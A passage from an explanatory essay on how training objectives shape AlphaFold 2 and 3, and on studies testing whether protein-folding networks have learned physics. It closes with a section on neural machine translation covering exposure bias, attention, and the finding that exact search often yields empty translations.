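The confidence term trains the network to predict its own accuracy, as measured by the local distance difference test (lDDT), which checks how well the distances from a residue to its neighbours match the true ones. On 10,795 chains newer than the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the predicted and actual scores, and the best-fitting line was close to the line where the two are equal.

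The first stage of AlphaFold 2's training has no violation penalty. The structure module treats residues as free-floating bodies and often breaks the chain while rearranging them, which lets it refine every part at once. Fine-tuning adds the penalty to discourage these breaks. A separate optimiser with a physical force field removes those that remain, which makes the structures chemically valid but not more accurate.

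*PSP* (2022) describes an independent retraining of AlphaFold 2 in which training collapsed because the violation loss was a hundred times larger on some examples than on the others. The main cause of these extreme values was the part of the loss that penalises overlapping atoms. Limiting the size of the term stabilised the run without reducing accuracy.

AlphaFold 2's training objective has no term that rewards hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold much of a folded protein together. Jumper and colleagues report that the model still forms them well, because the Protein Data Bank structures it was trained on contain them.

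### Training on predicted structures

Far fewer protein structures are known than sequences, so the designers also trained AlphaFold 2 on predicted structures, a method called self-distillation. They first trained a network with the objective above and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences. They then kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, taking 75 per cent of its examples from those predictions and 25 per cent from the PDB.

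Copying an earlier network could improve the new one because the new one had a harder task. It received only part of each alignment and a cropped piece of each protein, and had to match a structure that the first network had predicted from the full alignment. Jumper and colleagues report that this considerably improved accuracy. However, the target structures for most training examples were predictions, so the second network could be trained to reproduce errors that the first had predicted with high confidence.

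### Accuracy and what it depends on

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a blind contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. On 87 protein domains (parts that fold as units), its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures exclude the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues in each domain. The method also worked well outside the contest, with a median backbone error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 later protein chains that had no close match in the training data.

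Jumper and colleagues trained versions of the network with one component missing and found that many components contributed to the accuracy. They also tested the final network with smaller alignments on the CASP14 proteins, using the global distance test (GDT), which scores the overall match from 0 to 100. Two of the sequence databases came largely from genetic material collected in the environment. Removing one lowered the average score by 0.4 points and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores barely changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

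AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when fewer than about 30 sequences cover the typical position in an alignment, and improves little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can refine the details without it.

### When a whole chain faces the wrong way

Antibodies are a harder case because an antibody and the molecule it binds do not share an evolutionary history that would show which of their residues touch, so an alignment gives little information about how they fit together. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *FAFE* that AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold 2 for several chains, often predicted each chain well but turned one of them more than 90 degrees from its correct orientation.

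They trace part of the problem to FAPE. When two chains are nearly rigid and one is wrongly rotated by an angle θ, the rotational part of the error is proportional to

2√2 sin(θ/2)

This is the chordal distance, which corresponds to the straight line between two points on a circle rather than the arc. It grows more slowly as the orientation error θ approaches 180°. Reducing the error from 20° to 10° lowers the distance by 0.245, but going from 170° to 160° lowers it by only 0.032. Training therefore concentrates on complexes whose orientation is already roughly right and does little to correct the worst ones.

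Wu and colleagues propose frame-aligned frame error, which adds the angle θ itself to the comparison between frames, so that every degree of rotation counts equally. They fine-tuned AlphaFold-Multimer with a version of this loss that also removes the chordal part. The fine-tuned network correctly predicted 52.3 per cent of antibody complexes in their main test set, nearly three times the original network's share. For complexes whose target molecules were unlike those in the training data, it correctly predicted 43.8 per cent, twice the original share.

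The new loss accounts for only part of this gain, as an ablation on the second set shows:

| Network | Complexes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Original, no fine-tuning | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuned with FAPE | 25.0% |
| Fine-tuned with FAPE, errors combined by chain | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuned with the new loss | 37.5% |
| New loss, most confident prediction from five models | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on antibodies with FAPE already helped, and replacing FAPE with the new loss added about 6 percentage points to the best single-model result. All the shares are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of about 32 complexes, so the gain may amount to two more correct predictions. The AFsample method also reached 37.5 per cent without fine-tuning, by generating more than 200 predictions for each complex. FAPE has a clear mathematical weakness, but there is limited evidence that fixing it makes a large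 practical difference.

### AlphaFold 3 and learning to remove noise

AlphaFold 3 predicts complexes that can include DNA, RNA, drugs and metal ions as well as proteins. Frames and torsion angles designed for amino acids do not suit all of these, and AlphaFold 2's penalties for impossible chemistry needed careful tuning. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a different objective, called diffusion. The network is trained to predict the true coordinates of atoms from versions with random noise added. To predict a new complex, the system starts with random positions and removes the noise in many small steps.

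The amount of noise determines what the network has to learn. If the noise is small, the overall shape is still visible, and the network only has to correct details such as bond lengths. If the noise is large, the details are gone and the network has to infer the general arrangement from the sequence. In training, accuracy within individual chains came within 3 per cent of its peak after 20,000 steps, while accuracy where proteins meet took 60,000 steps to get that close.

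Diffusion also avoids a problem with predicting a single answer. Suppose an atom lies 1.5 Å to the left of its neighbour in half of the known structures and 1.5 Å to the right in the other half. The single guess with the lowest squared error is the average, which puts the atom on top of its neighbour. A denoising network gives nearly the same answer when the noise is large. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 Å has moved the atom to 1 Å on the right, the best guess for its true position is 0.02 Å to the right. If the standard deviation is 0.5 Å, an atom at the same noisy position almost certainly belongs on the right, and the best guess is 1.50 Å. As the system removes the noise, the atom settles on one side or the other, at a realistic distance.

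Each finished structure thus has sharp local details even where the network is unsure which structure is correct. Abramson and colleagues say this allowed them to drop the violation penalties and the torsion angles. The denoising error is not the whole loss, though. Online notes on *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* give it in this form:

L = w × (squared error + α × bond error) + smooth lDDT loss

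The factor w depends on the amount of noise, and α is 0 in the first stage of training and 1 in fine-tuning. The last term is a version of the lDDT score with a usable gradient. Results from *SimpleFold* (2025), a later model built on a similar principle, suggest that, at least in that model, denoising alone is enough for the general shape but the finest details need such a term. Fine-tuning without the term lowered the average lDDT score from 0.767 to 0.711 but left a measure of the overall fold at 0.831.

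The new objective did not eliminate chemical errors either. On a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules bound to them, 4.4 per cent of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness somewhere, even though the system penalises such errors when choosing among candidate structures. It also sometimes places atoms, or even whole chains, on top of one another. Goddard and Croll (2026) report that AlphaFold 3 and two similar programs give over 50 per cent of small molecules the wrong bonds or handedness. This figure includes errors in bond type, so it is not directly comparable with the 4.4 per cent. In one case, AlphaFold 3 predicted a flat ring instead of a puckered one, which makes the molecule a different chemical. Dropping the penalties from the training objective made training simpler, but predictions still need to be checked for chemical validity.

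### Invented structure in disordered regions

Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws them with low confidence, as long, ribbon-like loops that users can easily recognise. Other low-confidence regions look different. In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide low-confidence regions into three types: near-predictive, pseudostructure and barbed wire.

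At first, AlphaFold 3 filled disordered regions with compact structure that looked plausible but did not exist. It generates structures by removing noise, which gives sharp details but also leads to one definite structure even when the chain has none. Training on the PDB does little to correct this, because experiments often cannot locate the atoms in such regions, in which case the archive has no coordinates for them.

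To reduce the structure that AlphaFold 3 invented in disordered regions, its designers supplemented the training data with predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer. Those predictions show disordered regions as extended loops, which AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate. Abramson and colleagues call this cross-distillation and report that it greatly reduced the invented structure. They also adjusted the ranking of candidate predictions to favour those with more exposed surface. The loops are a convention inherited from the older network and do not show how a disordered chain moves, but readers are less likely to mistake them for a real fold. AlphaFold 3 still invents some structure, usually with very low confidence.

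### The structure most likely to be in the archive

Proteins move, and many switch between shapes, but the PDB mostly records single, static structures, so even a perfect score on these objectives would not capture everything a protein does. Cereblon, a human protein that some drugs target, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is bound. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. Running it repeatedly from different random starts also does not produce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution. A network meant to predict other states needs a different training target. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) presents one such model, whose loss includes penalties for errors in the chain's overall size and in the distance between its ends.

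Jumper and colleagues state that AlphaFold 2 is trained to predict the shape "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure", meaning a structure in the Protein Data Bank. This archive contains proteins that experimenters studied under many conditions, often attached to other molecules that AlphaFold 2 does not receive as input. Some proteins, for example, fold only around haem, the iron-containing group that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold 2 can predict their folded shape accurately without haem in its input, because the archive contains these proteins in that shape.

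## How folding networks arrive at a structure, and whether they have learned physics

A protein chain folds because some shapes have a lower free energy than others. This energy depends on how the atoms attract and repel one another and the surrounding water. AlphaFold's training objective mainly measures agreement with known structures and does not include this energy. A network could do well on such an objective by learning something close to the energy, by recognising which known structures a sequence resembles, or both. For ordinary proteins, these approaches lead to much the same predictions. The predictions can differ when researchers mutate a protein heavily or design a new one, because a resemblance to known proteins may then be misleading.

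A correct prediction also does not explain how a real chain folds into its final shape. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025), a review, describes AlphaFold as a black box that "tells us nothing about why only some sequences fold".

### Intermediate structures

AlphaFold 2 passes a protein through 48 blocks of layers before it produces coordinates. Each block updates the representation of the alignment and a table with one entry for every pair of residues. The distances among any three residues A, B and C have to be consistent, so the designers included operations that update the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C. After the last block, the network feeds its result back into the first, for four passes in all.

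To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a separate structure module for each block to turn that block's output into coordinates. With 48 blocks and four passes, they got 192 intermediate structures for each protein. After the first few blocks, the structures mostly improved in small, steady steps.

The number of blocks needed varied widely between proteins. The network found the right shape for both domains of LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, within the first few blocks, but kept adjusting how they fit together. Orf8, a coronavirus protein of only 106 residues, needed nearly all of them, and the network rearranged its helices and strands several times before reaching a good structure.

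Like other probes, these structure modules do not show whether later blocks use the information in the form the modules read out. The successive shapes also reflect the network's computation, and a real protein chain need not pass through the same shapes as it folds.

### What training builds first

DeepMind did not release the training code for AlphaFold 2. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system in *OpenFold*, trained it from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. Their network reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 3 per cent of training time.

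The network learned short pieces of protein before whole ones. After 1,000 steps, the average GDT score (out of 100) was above 50 for fragments of ten residues but below 10 for whole proteins. By step 3,000, the scores were about 90 and 70. Helices appeared first, then sheets (strands lying side by side), then rarer elements, roughly in order of how common they are. The network produced these elements accurately only when the overall shape was nearly final. However, the software that identifies them depends on precise hydrogen bonds, so the network may have placed them approximately earlier.

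Ahdritz and colleagues also removed almost all sheets from one network's training data and almost all helices from another's. Both networks still had average lDDT scores above 0.7 (out of 1) on proteins that contain sheets and helices. A network trained on 1,000 chains scored 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 proteins, had a median of 0.62 in the contest it entered, though on different proteins.

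These results are good evidence that the network does not simply store a catalogue of complete folds, because it could not look up a fold that was missing from its training data. The researchers conclude that it learns mainly from local patterns. This does not show that it has learned physics, since an alignment contains a good deal of information about structure.

### Chemistry first, distances later

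In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find out which parts of a network determine the predicted shape. They studied OpenFold, which has the design of AlphaFold 2; Boltz-1, which is similar to AlphaFold 3; and ESMFold. ESMFold uses no alignment and starts instead from the representations of a protein language model, which has learned to fill in hidden residues. Each network has a trunk of 48 blocks that maintains one vector for every residue (the sequence representation) and one for every pair of residues (the pair table).

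The researchers chose 200 target proteins and took donor regions from the Protein Data Bank. In a typical experiment, the donor contained a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side, and the target had a helix in the corresponding place. They copied the donor's activations for 15 to 20 residues into the network's run on the target and checked whether it predicted a hairpin there. They also did the reverse, with helices as donors. When they copied both representations in all 48 blocks, about 40 per cent of roughly 10,000 experiments produced the donor's shape.

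They then patched one block at a time in the roughly 4,000 successful cases. In ESMFold and OpenFold, copying the sequence representation worked best in early blocks, while copying the pair table worked in later ones. Success rates were lower across all the original cases, but the pattern was the same. It also appeared with larger sheets and with contacts between residues far apart in the chain.

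Information moves from the sequence representation to the pair table in the first ten or so blocks. After the researchers patched the sequence representation in the first block, ESMFold's pair table quickly came to resemble the donor's. When they blocked the updates from sequence to pairs during this period, the resemblance did not develop. Removing these updates in early blocks almost eliminated hairpin formation, while removing them after block 12 had no effect.

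Boltz-1 fits the description less well. It transfers sequence information to the pair table only in a short module before the main trunk, so its first stage is very brief. Patching its pair table worked from block 3 to block 47, even after the researchers excluded badly formed structures, so the effect was not confined to late blocks.

Lu and colleagues next asked what the early blocks transfer. They began with electric charge, because opposite charges on facing strands help to hold a natural hairpin together. They averaged the representations of positively charged residues, subtracted the average for negatively charged ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction v in the network's internal space. They then changed the vectors s for two neighbouring helices in a target protein, leaving its actual sequence alone:

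first helix: s → s + αv

second helix: s → s − αv

The change marks the helices as oppositely charged inside the network, and α sets its strength. All three networks began to predict hairpins in place of some of the helix pairs, mainly when the researchers made the change in early blocks. Marking both strands of an existing hairpin with the same charge pushed them about 10 Å further apart on average. Random changes of equal size had weaker effects.

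A similar experiment used hydrophobicity, the tendency of some residues to avoid water. The researchers took helices with one hydrophobic side and reversed the models' internal signal for hydrophobicity on the two sides. The side that had been hydrophobic became more exposed, by 43 percentage points in ESMFold, 39 in OpenFold and 24 in Boltz-1.

In late blocks, the pair table works roughly as a map of distances. A linear probe explained about 90 per cent of the variation in distance between residues. Shifting entries in the probe's direction for shorter distances brought strands together and produced hairpins, most often in the middle and late blocks. Multiplying the whole table by a constant before it entered the structure module made the predicted protein expand or contract.

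The three networks' tables are similar enough to be partly interchangeable. After a linear conversion, patches from OpenFold's table produced the donor's shape in ESMFold in up to about 15 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for patches from ESMFold itself.

The charge experiments show that these networks use chemical properties and that their predictions change in the direction physics would predict. They do not show that the networks calculate forces, because facing strands with opposite charges are common in known structures, and a network that had learned only this association would respond in the same way. Some of the altered predictions also had broken chains or overlapping atoms, and nobody has tested whether real proteins would adopt the new shapes.

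A second study of ESMFold, *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), found a similar division of labour by another method. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are often easier to interpret than individual units. The researchers trained dictionaries on five of the trunk's 48 blocks and compared the entries with the language model's final layer.

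The language model already contained information about single residues, such as whether one takes part in a chemical reaction. In the trunk, this information became harder to read, while relations between residues became much easier to read. Adding the trunk's dictionary entries to the language model's output raised the AUC by 0.32 for detecting residues in contact and by 0.09 for telling whether neighbouring strands run in the same or opposite directions. The trunk receives no new measurements of the protein, so these gains mean it works out relations that a simple probe could not extract from the language model's final layer.

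### The case for a learned energy function

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) make the strongest argument that AlphaFold has learned something like physics, in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They separate the problem of judging how well a given shape suits a sequence from the problem of finding the best shape among an astronomical number of possibilities. They propose that AlphaFold 2 has learned to judge shapes from the sequence alone but needs an alignment of related sequences to find the best one. In their account, the alignment leads it to roughly the right region, and the later layers then move downhill to a nearby minimum.

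They call the learned judgement an energy function, though it is not a literal thermodynamic energy. Its optimum is near the natural structure, and its values broadly follow the probability that the sequence will adopt each shape.

To test this, they gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence without an alignment, together with a candidate structure. They entered the candidate as a template, an input normally used for known structures of related proteins. They removed the template's sequence and nearly all its side-chain atoms so that these could not reveal which protein it came from. They then multiplied together two of the network's confidence scores and the similarity between the candidate and the structure that the network produced. The similarity matters because the network might disregard a poor candidate and predict a different structure with high confidence.

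The test covered 133 proteins, with thousands of candidate structures for each. The researchers compared AlphaFold 2 with DeepAccNet, a network designed to estimate how accurate a structure is, and with the hand-designed energy function in the Rosetta software. The TM-score measures how well two structures match overall on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means they have the same fold.

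| Method | Rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of top choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without an alignment or a candidate structure, AlphaFold 2 predicted these proteins with an average TM-score of only 0.408. It could therefore recognise good structures that it could not find on its own. It also outperformed every specialised method at choosing among other teams' CASP14 entries.

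If the search is the weak point, a better search should improve predictions. Roney and Ovchinnikov connected two copies of AlphaFold 2, one to generate candidate structures and one to score them, and used gradients from the second to improve the candidates. For 50 of 123 proteins, this raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 over the ordinary prediction without an alignment. In other cases, the search got stuck on poor structures with low confidence.

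A network can learn to predict structures without learning to rank them. Ahdritz and colleagues found that OpenFold networks could predict many structures fairly well after only brief training but had not learned the energy function.

These results show that AlphaFold 2 does more than extract contacts from an alignment, but they don't establish how it scores a structure. Every training example pairs a natural sequence with its folded shape, and a detailed statistical summary of such pairs would also have its optimum near natural structures. Such a summary would meet the loose definition of an energy function without being reliable for shapes and sequences far from those examples.

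### Where the energy function holds

*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (Walker, Fujimura and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AlphaFold's scores reflect how strongly molecules bind. LC8 is a small protein that attaches to short stretches of many other proteins. AlphaFold placed almost every test sequence at LC8's binding site, including sequences that do not bind, but a combination of ten of its confidence scores separated binders from nonbinders with an AUC of 0.93.

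The scores were much worse at showing how tightly a sequence binds. Across 108 predictions for sequences with measured binding strengths, no single score explained more than about 10 per cent of the variation. In one group of 18 predictions for similar sequences of equal length, the best score explained about 60 per cent, but the researchers compared many groups and scores, so some high figures could be due to chance. They conclude that AlphaFold has learned an energy function that is inaccurate but still useful. They cite Duignan's proposal that the learned function should have the same minima as the real one, because the training data are mostly structures at those minima, and that it should differ from the real one at higher energies.

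Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, looked beyond the minima by reducing and slightly smoothing the weights in more and more of AlphaFold 2's blocks. Mehta also gave the network small alignments so that its weights would have more influence. For the protein ubiquitin, contacts disappeared from the predictions in the order that folding experiments had established. Random changes of the same size produced only broken chains.

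The other two proteins in the study gave less support. KaiB can switch between two folds. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts one of them, and weakening the network did not produce the other in any of five separately trained versions. For alpha-synuclein, which has no fixed structure, each version produced a different set of shapes. The ubiquitin result suggests that the weights contain some information about which contacts are most stable, but it comes from a single protein that experimenters have studied exceptionally well.

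### Sequences that should not fold

The training data contain hardly any examples of mutations that destroy a protein's structure, so a network could learn to compare folded shapes perfectly without learning whether a chain folds at all. Suppose a chain has an energy, in arbitrary units, of −10 in shape A, −6 in shape B and −5 when unfolded. It will fold into A. A mutation adds 7 to the energy of both folded shapes, giving −3 for A and 1 for B. The chain now unfolds, because −5 is the lowest of the three energies, but A is still lower than B. A network that has learned only to choose between folded shapes predicts A both times. AlphaFold also has to output coordinates for every sequence, so only a low confidence score can indicate that a chain has no stable fold.

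In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 with mutations of this kind. They replaced up to 70 per cent of the residues in each of 200 proteins with deliberately unsuitable ones, such as large polar residues in place of small hydrophobic ones. They favoured the middle of the chain, which is more likely to lie in the protein's core. A version that targeted buried residues directly gave nearly the same results.

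On average, single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold when 40 per cent of their residues were changed, but the predicted folds broke down at 70 per cent. Deleting 10 per cent of residues also left most single-chain folds intact. Interfaces between chains were more sensitive, and about half changed substantially when 20 per cent of residues were changed. AlphaFold 3's average ranking score fell from 0.73 with 5 per cent of residues changed to 0.62 with 20 per cent, and at 40 per cent it was below 0.6, the usual threshold for high confidence.

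The researchers did not make the mutated proteins, so some may still fold. But most are very unlikely to fold after changes designed to be so destructive. The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that AlphaFold 3 has learned physics that applies to any sequence. This holds even if the mutated sequences were unfamiliar to the network, because the laws of physics apply equally to them. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the network can compare folded shapes with one another, since it may lack only the ability to compare them with the unfolded state.

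Among natural proteins, two sequences that share 60 per cent of their residues nearly always have the same fold. A network can therefore do very well on its training data by predicting the family's fold, but this shortcut can fail when someone has chosen mutations to disrupt the structure. The alignment reinforces the shortcut. In the main experiment, the researchers mutated the target sequence but left its relatives unchanged. When they searched for relatives again with the mutated sequence, the predictions changed slightly less, presumably because the search still found much the same family.

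ESMFold, which receives no alignment, was much more sensitive to mutations. Its predicted folds broke down at mutation levels between 20 and 40 per cent. Feldman and colleagues point out that this sensitivity does not make its new predictions correct. A network's prediction can also change because the sequence no longer resembles those it was trained on.

Proteins that switch folds provide a fairer test, because the alternative is a folded shape that AlphaFold could output. The researchers mutated 15 such proteins, focusing on residues that experiments had linked to the switch. With up to 40 per cent of residues changed, the predictions remained close to the original fold (average TM-score 0.63). *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) examined 46 pairs of proteins with similar sequences but regions known to fold differently. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same structure for both members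 of a pair. The predicted regions differed by only 2.0 Å on average, although the predictions were 7.4 Å from the experimental structures.

This is evidence that the network cannot reliably compare the energies of two folds, but it is not conclusive, because some of these proteins change shape with their surroundings, which AlphaFold 3 may not receive as input. The confidence scores did differ, averaging 77 in the switching regions and 82 elsewhere.

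Whether confidence measures energy is also open to question. When Feldman and colleagues used AlphaFold 3 to make five predictions of the same protein, its ranking score picked the most accurate one only about a quarter of the time, little better than chance. The chosen prediction's TM-score was on average only about 0.01 below the best one's, because the five were usually similar. Confidence can therefore separate good structures from bad ones, as Roney and Ovchinnikov found, without resolving small differences among good ones.

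### Ligands in ruined binding sites

A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, often in a pocket lined with residues that attract it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) destroyed such pockets and checked whether the predicted ligands moved. They compared AlphaFold 3 with the similar systems RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

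Their first example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed every residue in the binding pocket to glycine, which has almost no side chain. This removed the positive charges that hold the negatively charged ATP in place, but all four systems still put ATP in the pocket. The researchers then changed the residues to phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should have filled the pocket. Two systems still placed ATP entirely inside it, and the other two kept it nearby. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Because CDK2 was in the training data, the researchers repeated the tests on the enzyme MEK1 bound to a drug-like inhibitor, a complex that was not in the data. Three of the four systems again left the inhibitor almost where it had been, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom had not placed it correctly even in the original complex.

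They then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the ligands that it had originally placed within 2 Å of the correct position stayed there after each kind of damage. A high confidence score was a weak safeguard against this error. Among predictions scoring above 80, 78 per cent were correct for the intact proteins, and between 42 and 52 per cent still had the ligand in its original position after the pocket was gone.

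The phenylalanine test is stronger evidence than the glycine test. Training structures show ligands that did bind, and the system must put the ligand somewhere, so leaving it in an empty pocket may be the best available guess even if a real ligand would drift away. A pocket full of phenylalanine has no room for the ligand, and the system could put it elsewhere. Leaving it there makes atoms overlap, which almost never happens in the training structures, so a lack of examples of failed binding cannot explain the error. This error is the clearest sign in these tests that a familiar overall pattern can outweigh the local interactions between atoms.

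The systems take some account of chemistry. Masters and colleagues attached more and more methyl groups to a sugar, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first group, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 barely moved it.

### Dependence on related sequences

Feldman and Skolnick also ran AlphaFold 3 on 400 single-chain proteins with and without alignments. Removing the alignments lowered the average TM-score from 0.94 to 0.54. Proteins lost about as much of their internal structural information whether or not they had relatives in the training data, so those relatives did not make up for a missing alignment.

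The number of relatives had little effect on accuracy, which held up until the researchers had removed more than 99 per cent of the alignment, leaving an average of 47 sequences. In a smaller test on 61 proteins, ten relatives chosen at random brought accuracy close to that of the full alignment. Ten near-copies of the target barely helped, because they show little about which residues can change. Predictions made with as many as 100 sequences from unrelated proteins were no better than those made with no alignment.

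Ten sequences are too few to identify contacts from paired mutations alone. Suppose every position in a protein of 200 residues is positive or negative at random in each sequence. The chance that two positions have opposite charges in all ten sequences is 1 in 1,024. The protein has 19,900 pairs of positions, so about 19 would do so by chance. To predict an accurate structure from so little evidence, the network must already contain a lot of information about which structures are plausible.

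Feldman and Skolnick compare AlphaFold 3 to an advanced system for recognising known folds. Its dependence on alignments fits that description and the energy-function hypothesis equally well. Roney and Ovchinnikov's account implies that AlphaFold should fail without related sequences, and it did in their own test. The drop from 0.94 to 0.54 shows that AlphaFold 3 cannot generally fold a protein from its sequence alone, but it cannot show whether the model lacks knowledge of energies or a way to search.

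The same problem affects mutation tests without alignments. Feldman and Skolnick found that, without alignments, AlphaFold 3 gave badly wrong structures when only 10 per cent of residues were changed, whereas with them the TM-score was still about 0.70 at 40 per cent. The tolerance for mutations therefore comes largely from the alignment. Without it, the network has too little information to find the right fold in the first place, so removing it does not expose a more physical model.

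New training data could help distinguish between these explanations. Feldman and colleagues suggest adding destabilised mutants, misfolded proteins and several known shapes for each protein. If a network with AlphaFold's design then responded correctly to mutations in protein families it had not seen, the gap would be due to the examples and the objective. If it improved only on families it had seen, the architecture or the reliance on alignments would be the more likely cause.

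## Translation: the most probable sentence and the best translation

A sentence can have hundreds of good translations, but a translation network usually trains on only one of them, written by a human translator. From many such examples, the network learns a probability for every possible output. Its designers must then decide how to use these probabilities to produce a single translation. Choosing the most probable sentence often gives very bad results, even though it seems like the natural choice.

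### Predicting the translator's next word

The training data are pairs of sentences, each with a source x and a human translation y. The network assigns a probability to each token of the translation, given the source and the preceding tokens of the human translation. The loss for the pair is the cross-entropy summed over all T tokens:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The last token is an end marker, so the network also learns when to stop. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

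As with image labels, the loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the answer in the data, which here is the word the translator chose, even if another word is equally good. If translators choose "begin" in half of the sentences where either word fits and "start" in the other half, the network minimises its average loss by giving each word half of the probability. A well-trained network therefore spreads its probability over many acceptable translations, and each one gets only a little.

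During training, the network always predicts the next word from the preceding words of the human translation. In use, it continues from its own words, and an early mistake can leave it with a beginning unlike any in its training data. If each word has a 98 per cent chance of being right when all the earlier ones are, a 30-word sentence has a 55 per cent chance of containing no mistake. The loss does not measure how well the network recovers in the other 45 per cent of cases.

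Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) linked it to hallucinations, which are fluent outputs unrelated to the source. They are a particular problem when the text comes from a field missing from the training data. Training the network on its own outputs reduced hallucinations, which suggests that exposure bias is part of the cause.

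### From fluent text to faithful translation

In the classic design, the network has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into a vector for each token, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Before writing each word, the decoder uses attention to draw information from the source tokens, with a query based on what it has written so far.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Older systems aligned each output word with particular source words. Attention instead gives every source word some weight, which makes it a soft alignment. The weights change smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can learn them from the translation loss without labelled alignments. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the most weight first to "Area",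 then to "Economic", then to "European".

Attention weights are only a rough guide to what the network uses. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) describes a German–English system whose attention was mostly one position away from the word it was translating. The loss rewards correct output words wherever the attention falls, and a neighbouring word's vector may also carry the necessary information.

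In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) examined translation networks at successive points in training, measuring how fluent the output was, how well it matched the source and how far its word order departed from the source order. The networks first learned to produce plausible text in the target language, then came close to translating word by word, and only later learned more complicated reordering. The same stages appeared in several models and language pairs. This sequence helps to explain why hallucinations are fluent, because a network can learn a good deal about which words follow one another without using the source.

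Many current translation systems are general language models, which learn from text in many languages as well as from paired translations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether such a model handles each language separately. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using a simplified copy of the model with more interpretable features, they found that all three questions activated shared features for smallness and for opposites, while language-specific features determined the language of the answer.

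They then changed these features inside the model. Replacing the feature for opposites with one for synonyms produced a synonym in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. These results show that the model uses the shared features. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But the sharing was incomplete, and English seemed to have a privileged role. Finding an opposite is also much simpler than translating a paragraph.

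### When the most probable output is empty

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible outputs of 20 tokens, so a translation system cannot check them all. Most systems have used beam search, which builds several partial translations from left to right. With a beam size of 10, the system extends each partial translation by every possible token, keeps the ten most probable results and repeats. Greedy search keeps only the most probable one at each step.

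In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) described a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Their program started with the translation that beam search had found. Because adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, the program could abandon any partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete one so far. They applied it to an English–German transformer on 2,169 test sentences. The table gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

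| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was the end marker alone, which means an empty translation. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The empty translation was also the most probable output for 47.7 per cent of sentences with an older recurrent network and 25.8 per cent with a larger transformer.

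A long translation has a low probability because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. Twenty words with a probability of 0.7 each give 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the network gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty output is more probable than the translation, even though the network gave every word in it a high probability.

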